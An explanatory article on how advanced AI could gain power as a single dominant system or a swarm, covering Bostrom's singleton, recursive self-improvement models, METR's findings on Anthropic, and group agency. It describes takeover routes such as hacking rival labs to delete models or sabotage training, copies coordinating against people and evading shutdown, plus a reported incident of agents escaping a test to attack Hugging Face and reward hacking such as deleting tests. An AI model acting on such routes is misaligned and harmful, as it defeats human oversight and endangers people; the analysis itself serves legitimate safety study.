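# Singleton or swarm: how advanced AI could gain power, and what corporations can teach about it

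## What do "singleton" and "swarm" mean?

Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have asked whether AI systems could come to hold power in their own right, and in what form. They mostly discuss two scenarios. In the first, usually called a "singleton", one system becomes so capable that no person, company or state can oppose it. In the second, usually called a "swarm", power passes to a large population of AI systems that trade, cooperate and compete with each other faster than people can follow, though none is especially powerful alone. In both scenarios, the AI systems can be compared to corporations, which are also not human and already own property, employ people and lobby governments.

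### A singleton is a world order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

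A democratic world republic would meet this definition, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) that nobody could threaten or thwart. A singleton could even arise without a government, through a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can detect and punish breaches, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to steer the whole world towards common goals.

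Bostrom also allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with differing goals, as a liberal democracy does. He imagines a machine singleton that people would hardly notice from day to day because it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security. But a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

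Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts more weight on coordination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to the book, gives its definition as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. In such problems, arms races for example, everyone would gain from acting together but each party has a reason not to. The 2005 essay already named this ability as the one property that all singletons share, but the two wordings can cover different cases, since a regime that nobody could overthrow might still fail to solve any problem it faced. The 2005 wording is more useful for asking how an AI could gain power, because it concerns who can stop whom. In the usual story, an AI reaches that position by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals together.

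Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. His estimate is not a forecast of AI takeover, because it counts a world republic or a shared moral code as a singleton, as well as a machine.

### AI agents and swarms

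An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it is given a web browser, a payment card and an instruction to book a trip.

Researchers' definitions of an AI agent vary widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which seems to include a thermostat. A much narrower one, from 2023, requires actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without the behaviour being specified in advance. The paper itself treats agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy (how far the system acts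 without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of domains in which it works). A system can be strong on one dimension and very weak on another. The program AlphaGo, for example, has very little generality because it can only play Go.

Agents can be hard to count, because what looks like one agent to its user may be several working together. One of the seven definitions allows a single agent architecture to consist of several agents, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 scholarly works, lists the ability to coordinate with other agents among the attributes of agentic AI.

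"Swarm" is used even more loosely. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* defines it as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports a more casual usage, in which any large number of agents is a swarm. For questions about power, the most useful definition falls between these two. A swarm is many AI agents that act at once and affect one another, whether they are copies of one model or different systems with different owners. The agents need not share a goal. For example, thousands of trading agents with conflicting orders could together crash a market.

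The word "swarm" spread widely after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when they escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CBS News, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages to one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compared such a swarm to a colony of bees, which he thought might be better understood as one mind.

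That comparison may overstate how unified the agents were. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that two models were involved, an internal research prototype called IM1 and, in parts of the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* recounts that some agents refused to join in, and that one of them described the project as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes instead of swarms. Either word carries an assumption, since "swarm" suggests interchangeable units and "tribe" suggests members with loyalties.

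### One agent or many, one centre of power or several

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations. According to the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), scholars in that field call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power, though some writers use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar. Writing on AI mostly uses the looser sense. In a unipolar world a single actor holds decisive power, while in a multipolar world several actors hold comparable power.

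Authors still disagree about who the actors in a multipolar scenario are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have modelled the odds of each outcome, call a scenario multipolar when several superintelligences shape the future between them. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, which is true of the present world. An argument that multipolar worlds are safe or dangerous can depend heavily on which definition its author has in mind.

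Whether a given centre of power contains one AI agent or many is a separate question from how many centres of power the world has. Singletons therefore don't always go with unipolar worlds, or swarms with multipolar ones. Each of the four combinations has a standard case.

| | One centre of power | Several centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at each centre | One dominant AI | A few rival AIs |
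| Many agents | Thousands of copies with one goal, stronger together than everyone else | A market of AIs with many owners |

One dominant AI is the classic singleton. Thousands of copies with one goal are a swarm, but they can also be a singleton if nobody else can resist them, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single body. A few rival AIs are like a handful of great powers, in that each is a unified agent and none can overrule the others. The most dispersed arrangement is a market, where many agents work for many owners, and much of the power may remain with the human firms and governments that own them.

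Which column of the table a swarm of copies belongs in depends on who controls the copies. Grace points out that even if the copies of one AI were together more capable than the rest of humanity, the AI might still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control the copies. She adds that control of new technologies is usually divided in this way. A million identical copies working for a million customers belong in the right-hand column. If those copies successfully pursued a common aim against their customers' instructions, they would move to the left-hand column, even though outsiders would see no change in the software market.

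The single centre of power does not have to be an AI. A world government that kept firm control over a market of AI agents would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the agents it controlled would be a large swarm.

### Optimisers and alignment

An optimiser is a process that searches for the options that score highest on some measure. One example is a reinforcement learning system, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe in terms from the field's standard textbook. The system observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns which action in each situation leads to the largest total reward.

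Many agents are optimisers, but some optimisers are not agents. A route planner compares thousands of routes, returns the fastest and then stops. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best, but it has no plan and sends no messages. Some agents hardly optimise at all and just follow instructions until the result is good enough. A company clearly acts, but it is much less clear that it searches for the highest score on anything, so it may not be an optimiser.

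Problems arise when the measure of success differs from what people wanted. War on the Rocks reports that OpenAI described much of the behaviour in the Hugging Face case as "reward hacking", meaning that the agents pursued a test score in ways the testers had not intended. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves intend. An agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and then deletes the tests, is misaligned in a small way.

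"The people it serves" could mean an AI's owner or humanity as a whole. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an AI aligned when its values match those of humanity, which is a much stricter standard than obedience to an owner. With one dominant AI, the outcome depends heavily on whether obeying its owner also serves humanity's values. In a market of many agents, each could serve its own owner faithfully, but the owners' interests could conflict and the result might be something hardly anybody wanted.

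### Political, social and financial power

Political power is the ability to make, enforce or block rules that bind other people. An AI system would have some political power if a ministry let it decide who receives a benefit and seldom reviewed its decisions. Social power is the ability to change what people believe, want or do without giving them orders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that people may form parasocial relationships with AI agents, which are one-sided attachments like those viewers form with television presenters. An AI companion that millions of people consulted before an election would have great social power. Financial power is control over money and what money buys. An agent with its own funds could hire other agents for skills it lacked.

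An agent that spends its owner's budget as instructed is using the owner's power rather than holding power of its own. It starts to hold power where the owner cannot correct it or has stopped trying to.

### The corporation

In law a corporation is a person separate from the people behind it. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist after its founders die. Its owners, the shareholders, elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders have limited liability, so someone who puts $1,000 into a company that collapses owing $10 million can normally lose no more than the $1,000. Because directors control assets in which others have the stake, the law imposes duties of loyalty and care on them. These duties address what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting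 someone who acts for you to serve your interests instead of their own.

Writers on AI discuss corporations for several reasons. Corporations are non-human and already have all three kinds of power. Their long legal history also offers answers to questions that AI agents raise again, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that rules on scope of authority, loyalty and delegation to sub-agents could help in analysing AI agents. Corporations also show how a group can act as a unit. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that AI agents could form "group agents" as people do in corporations. These are collectives whose beliefs, goals and decisions can differ from those of their members. The paper also mentions fully automated firms, in which AI agents would fill all the roles.

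### How the debate moved from one AI to many

For a long time, most work on AI safety focused on a single AI system, and Tomašev and colleagues observe that most current methods still do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This doesn't address what happens when a thousand such models interact. Some early work did consider a world with many AIs. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's guide, objected that new technologies typically spread through the whole world before a small group can use them to dominate. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from many task-bounded AI services working together than from one all-purpose agent.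 LessWrong's collection of posts on multipolar scenarios includes Jesse Clifton on deploying AI in multipolar settings (2020), Andrew Critch on what failure would look like in such a world (2021), and Akbir Khan on why multi-agent safety matters (2022). By December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues were urging serious attention to "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that arises from a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

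Practice then changed quickly. As late as June 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared existing AIs to cavemen because each worked in isolation. By autumn 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI was sometimes training its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach objectives together. In September the company announced that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Davenport called for a ban on large swarms, arguing that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That number is his rough judgement, but it is easy to accept that people would struggle to keep track of 10,000. In November Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argued that making each model well-behaved individually is not enough once the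 models collaborate.

The older worry about a singleton remains. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. IBTimes UK reports that he also warned in the same essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. This process is central to most accounts of how one system could pull ahead of everyone else.

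## How could a single AI come to outweigh everyone else?

In the usual argument, one developer starts with an AI that is somewhat better at AI research than its rivals' AIs. That AI improves itself or designs a successor that is even better at AI research, and the process repeats. Each round widens the lead until nobody else can match or resist the AI, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage. It then uses this advantage to keep rivals from catching up, for example by sabotaging their computers or persuading governments to ban their work.

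The idea that the gap would widen is the oldest part of the argument. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be better than any person at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was less sure in January 2026. He considered the position of an AI trying to become a singleton. Its chances depend on how far ahead it starts, what returns it gets from improving itself, how long each cycle of improvement takes, and whether attack is easier than defence. Millidge thought the conditions it would need were quite restrictive, and that the evidence, though weak, suggested they would not be met.

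### What a head start is worth

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the length of a lead and the speed of improvement work together. Suppose that capability is a single quantity, that every developer's capability doubles every T months, and that the leader is L months ahead. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as its nearest rival. A lead of four months gives these ratios:

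| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to one rival |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

A four-month lead is a minor advantage if capability doubles once a year, but an enormous one if it doubles twice a month. Millidge similarly says that a single AI could outweigh everyone else only if its doubling time during self-improvement is much shorter than its lead.

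Several rivals together are harder to outweigh than one. If the leader faces five equally capable rivals whose strengths add up, it must be more than five times as capable as each of them. L/T must then exceed log2(5), which is about 2.3, so a leader with a four-month head start would need to double its capability at least every 1.7 months.

In this model, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays constant. At time t the leader's capability is 2^(t/T) and the rival's is 2^((t−L)/T), so the ratio is always 2^(L/T). A leader that is twice as capable as its rival today will still be twice as capable in ten years, even though both will have improved greatly. Steady exponential growth therefore can't turn a small lead into a large one. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks, because the leader then reaches each period of faster growth first. If the doubling time fell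 from four months to one and stayed there, with the rival still four months behind, the ratio would rise from 2 to 16. If progress slowed down instead, the ratio would fall back towards 1.

The model also equates capability with power. Millidge notes that among people, intelligence correlates only loosely with political and economic power. The model further assumes that rivals need as long as the leader did to make the same progress. Hoffman suggests they may need less time, because reproducing something known to work can be easier than discovering it.

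### Does improvement feed on itself?

The main question about recursive self-improvement is whether the doubling time shrinks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that people use the term for very different things, from any technology that contributes to its own progress to one that fully automates that progress. They prefer to ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computer chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

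Their models centre on algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. If efficiency rises by 1%, the same chips produce a more capable AI, which finds further improvements faster, but the easiest improvements are already gone. If the rate of discovery rises by more than 1% on balance, growth accelerates. A rise of exactly 1% gives exponential growth. With anything less, efficiency keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate.

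The condition for acceleration is a + b × c > 1, where a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new discoveries, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Good's argument concerns b and c, the loop in which smarter machines make discoveries that lead to still smarter machines. But if a is low enough, because good ideas are running out, machines could keep designing better machines for ever without an explosion, so even full automation of AI research would not guarantee one.

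Most of the historical evidence counts against a single AI coming to outweigh everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that a is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which means that steady progress there has required more and more researchers. Millidge offers the semiconductor industry as a possible counterexample because, as far as he knows, its spending and staff did not grow exponentially throughout the long run of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The estimates seem to contradict him about semiconductors, but they support his general view that returns are diminishing.

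Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration that had already begun. Experiments need computing power, and some research decisions may still need human judgement. If half the computing power used in training went to a process that AI couldn't improve, even eliminating the other half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up on the parts of the work that AI does well and then stalls on the rest.

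The length of the cycle is another constraint. Older accounts of an intelligence explosion, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's, imagined an AI rewriting itself within hours or even seconds. According to Millidge, training a successor now commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a four-month head start might complete one cycle or none before its rival caught up. He allows that some improvements could come faster if an AI learned on the job or rewrote the software around its core model. New chips and power supplies would still take months or years.

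### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many test results into one score. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least roughly 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain in the April 2026 system card (the document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In early 2025, when index scores were 16 points lower, the gain was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below that threshold. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but the return per point appears to be rising.

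Newer evidence from inside Anthropic makes the loop look stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, with anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. Its best guess was that about 80% of this came from AI itself, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development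 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that it saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months.

Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimates also cover only "well-specified tasks", and the choice of index matters. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend by outside estimates of Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. He suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. If so, it may be a better guide to self-improvement than Epoch's index, but a worse one to power in general.

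Faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Many people would call that an ordinary research advance.

Anthropic's own figures point the same way as METR's. In September the company said that its model Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, up from almost none in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5,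 about six weeks before METR's report.

Staff with access to the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles about every five points. If the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the staff's answers would therefore put Anthropic past the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But those answers came from informal polls and interviews, and total research output rises less than people's speed at their own tasks, because research also depends on experiments and computing power.

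Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts the threshold as met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

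None of this amounts to the runaway process that Good described. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Still, a doubled pace would affect the balance between developers. If everyone's doubling time halves and the leader stays the same number of months ahead, the leader's ratio in the lead-time model is squared, so 2 becomes 4. If only one developer speeds up, its lead also gets longer. A company that makes two years of progress in one, while its rivals make one, adds a year to its lead every year. METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings do not show whether rivals are speeding up too.

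### How long leads last

Leads in public rankings are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay in first place longer than any of its models. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and it outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, also from OpenAI, by about three points. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, a tie given the margins of error. By early September, Anthropic ranked first among developers, OpenAI second and Meta third on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

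Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cybersecurity lag may matter more, since hacking is one of the quickest ways to turn a technical lead into power.

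Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithmic efficiency currently grows by a factor of three to ten each year. At those rates, a developer with a four-month lead in algorithms alone would get roughly as much from its chips as a rival would get from 1.4 to 2.2 times as many. Even if progress were twice as fast as the highest estimate, so that efficiency grew a hundredfold each year, the lead would be equivalent to having 4.6 times as many chips, slightly less than the developer would need to match five equal rivals combined.

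This evidence covers only released models, which is its main weakness. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and Rodriguez reports that all three are better than anything the public has seen. Other developers may also have unreleased models, so the true gaps could be wider or narrower than the published ones. An AI approaching a decisive advantage might never appear in a ranking, because its owner could gain more by keeping it for internal research than by selling access.

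### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A leader still has to turn its lead into an advantage that rivals can't undo, and the time this takes can matter as much as the size of the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model centres on this timing. In the model, a second AI starts later than the first and then needs time to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if it can plan and carry out an attack before that defence is ready. If the second AI starts four months later and needs two months to prepare, the attack succeeds if planning and carrying it out takes less than six months.

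If this is right, recursive self-improvement may not be needed. A leader whose rival is months behind could win without widening the gap if a decisive attack took only days. The philosophers consider someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. With the probabilities they assign, the chance that one AI prevails is at least 92%. Those probabilities are only an example, and the simplest version of the model has just two AIs, no bargaining, and attacks that always succeed against an unprepared target. The main difficulty is that the model defines an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any actor without a defence. Nobody knows whether an AI could do this to a large company in days, let alone to a government that could cut off its electricity.

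Millidge thinks the fastest method would be to break into rival laboratories' computers. The AI could delete their models, or plant small faults that spoiled their training without anyone noticing. Winning political office or buying up the world's supply of chips would probably take too long for an AI with a lead of only a few months. He thinks computer security has generally favoured the defender, but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

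Recent evidence shows attacks getting cheaper. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This helps attackers but gives the leader no special advantage, since anyone can download GLM-5.3. The leader needs attacks that its rivals can't copy or block to gain a decisive advantage.

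Even if an AI destroyed all the rival systems in one attack, the people who built them would still know how to do it and could start again wherever they found enough chips. To become a singleton, the AI would have to monitor the world's computing power for as long as anyone might use it to build a competitor.

### Small leads and coalitions

A leader might also pull ahead gradually, without a breakthrough or an attack. A larger AI project earns more money, buys more chips and makes faster progress, which earns it more money. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which the player with the most land gets the most cities, soldiers and science, and eventually cannot lose.

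But growth in proportion to size, which Millidge assumes, is not enough for this route. If every project grows by 10% a month, the leader gains more in absolute terms but its ratio to the others stays the same, as in the lead-time model. The leader has to grow at a faster rate than its rivals, and a slightly faster rate raises the ratio slowly. If the leader grows by 10% a month and its rival by 8%, the ratio takes more than three years to double.

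Hoffman suggests that the leading project could progress faster because its prestige attracts the best researchers and it can keep its best AI for its own research. Other factors could narrow its lead. Renting out its AI also helps its competitors, secrets leak, and intelligence may have diminishing returns. Large human organisations slow down as they grow because their members pursue their own interests and struggle to communicate. Millidge expects AIs to mostly avoid these problems, though adding more AIs to a task also has diminishing returns.

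Rivals can respond by joining forces. Millidge observes that players in multiplayer strategy games expect the leader's advantage to snowball, so they ally against whoever is ahead. An AI that could beat any one of its rivals might still lose to several of them together, and the more rivals it faces, the higher the L/T it needs. It needs an L/T of 2.3 against five equal rivals and 3.3 against ten. Millidge therefore expects that unless one AI gains a decisive advantage early on, the likely result is a fairly stable group of several powerful AIs. This doesn't settle whether such a group would be safer for people than a singleton.

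Governments and local communities can also resist an AI project, because it needs land, electricity and permits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Coalitions have weaknesses too. Any member might do better by making a private deal with the leader. Hoffman adds that joint policing can fail if an aggressor seizes enough to defend itself before the others react. The others also have to know that someone is pulling ahead. Every player in a game can see the map, but METR took 11 weeks to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, using privileged access that Anthropic's competitors don't have.

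## When do many AIs act as one agent?

A coalition against a leading AI can fall apart because any member might do better by making a private deal. A single agent has no members, so it can't fall apart this way. It therefore matters whether a swarm is more like a coalition or a single agent. Philosophers have long asked much the same question about companies, courts and states.

### What makes a group an agent

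The best-known account comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) applies it to AI. On this account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of its beliefs. List gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes to get it. The definition doesn't require a brain, so a robot or a company can be an agent. A company's beliefs might be recorded in its accounts, and its goals in a plan its board has approved.

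People don't form a group agent just by acting together. List denies that striking workers are a group agent, even if they coordinate and share an intention, because each worker still decides individually. But the members of a real group agent can disagree bitterly about what it should do. List's test is whether we need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour. Economists, for example, predict what a firm will do by treating it as one profit-maximiser, and scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two players. If our best explanations have to refer to a group's beliefs and goals, List thinks we have a provisional reason to accept that the group really has them.

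List describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on "social" hardware instead of electronics. He says that research on systems of many AIs mostly studies how the agents interact, and focuses less on when the whole system becomes an agent itself. Under his conditions, a swarm would need beliefs and goals of its own, in addition to those of its members, to count as an agent.

### The discursive dilemma

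The "discursive dilemma" shows why a group's beliefs can't simply be whatever most of its members believe. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, puts the wider problem of combining many judgements into one at the centre of their theory.

Suppose that three AI agents must decide whether to launch a product. They agree to launch it if it is both profitable and legal, and not otherwise. They then vote on all three questions:

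| | Profitable? | Legal? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The group has agreed to launch any product that is profitable and legal, accepts that this product is both, and refuses to launch it.

The group could vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow. It would then launch the product, although two of the three agents oppose the launch. Or it could vote only on the launch and cancel it, which contradicts the majority's view of the conditions. *The Discursive Dilemma* (Futility Closet, 2016) quotes Pettit as saying that starting from the conditions can mean "adopting a course that a majority individually reject". It can even mean adopting a course that everyone rejects. If the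 agents add a third condition, that the product is safe, and each agent doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one. The group then launches the product even though all three agents would have voted against it.

List cites formal results showing that the problem extends beyond majority voting. In general, a group can't stay consistent if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question. It needs a procedure that sometimes overrules the majority. Two groups with the same mix of opinions among their members can therefore reach opposite decisions if their procedures differ.

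Larger groups can face the dilemma more often. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of judging the product profitable and, independently, a 60% chance of judging it legal. With three agents, the chance of a contradiction is about 12%. With a thousand, a contradiction is almost certain, because about 600 agents will accept each condition but only about 360 will accept both. If both chances were 80%, about 640 agents would accept both, and a contradiction would almost never arise. Copies of one AI model probably wouldn't judge independently, and if they all gave the same answers, there would be no dilemma.

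Some philosophers doubt that any of this shows that groups are agents. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. On that view, the dilemma is about how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist. Others point out that members can vote strategically. Agent B opposes the launch because it thinks the product is illegal. If B also votes "not profitable", against its real opinion, the profitability condition fails and the group rejects the launch. The group then officially believes that the product is unprofitable only because B voted strategically.

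Strategic voting is a strong objection when members have their own agendas, as people in companies usually do, but it is weaker for copies that want the same outcome, because they gain little by misleading each other. Even if the dilemma is only about design, the design matters for safety. In the example, a group that votes on the conditions launches a product that two of its three agents would have refused, one of them because it was illegal.

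### What copies of a model share

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input, so some people count the copies as one mind. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of their best one to three AIs. He said this would leave "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also expects millions of copies, perhaps by 2027, but notes that each could work independently on an unrelated task.

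*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an AI's goals come partly from training and partly from its instructions, its user's requests and the memories it has built up. Two copies with identical weights can therefore have opposite goals, as when one negotiates for the buyer of a house and the other for the seller.

Copies of an AI share an aim only if their instructions specify the same result for all of them, such as making one particular company richer. Identical instructions don't guarantee this. If a thousand copies are each told to make their own owner as rich as possible, they will compete for the same customers.

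Still, Kokotajlo's count could be right in the case that worries him most. Training might give every copy the same hidden goal, which would persist whatever instructions the copies received. Copies with identical weights would then share an aim, and the buyer's and seller's agents might cooperate without their owners' knowledge.

Copies with a common aim can still disagree about facts. Two copies might both want only what is best for the company, but differ because they have read different reports. A shared memory would remove many such disagreements if every copy consulted and trusted it. Fast communication also helps, but if the copies still disagree after hearing all the evidence, they need a procedure for deciding what to do, just as people do.

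### The danger of many copies with one aim

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a large population of AIs could be as dangerous as one superior mind. His argument, published as *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, requires only AIs about as capable as skilled people, not superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

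Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagined a developer that had just trained an AI able to do any job a person can do remotely. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had. Karnofsky concluded that if the copies were trying to disempower humanity, people would face a threat to civilisation.

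The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs coordinate against people. He makes this assumption openly and leaves the question of why they would to later essays. He shows what a population of AIs with a common aim could do, but not how likely such a population is.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe, perhaps by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them. He also doubts that early incidents would give enough warning, because revolutions can spread quickly once people see a chance of success.

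Would-be revolutionaries often hold back because nobody wants to go first and be punished alone. AI copies that cared only about a common result would have less reason to hesitate, because each could accept being shut down if the others succeeded. Copies that each wanted to finish their own task would face much the same problem as human rebels.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, which could keep each other in check. The Cold Takes essay replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against people. That is true, but the reply, like the main argument, assumes that they would. AIs that work for rival companies under different instructions have no obvious reason to do so, unless their training has given them similar goals.

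### How group size changes what AIs settle on

Copies can also reach a collective outcome that few of them would have chosen alone, even without voting. Flint, Aiello and colleagues demonstrated this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (PNAS, August 2026). They used the "naming game", a standard way of studying how conventions form. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. The agents remember only their last five rounds, and nobody tells them that they belong to a larger group. Over many rounds, the whole population usually settles on one word.

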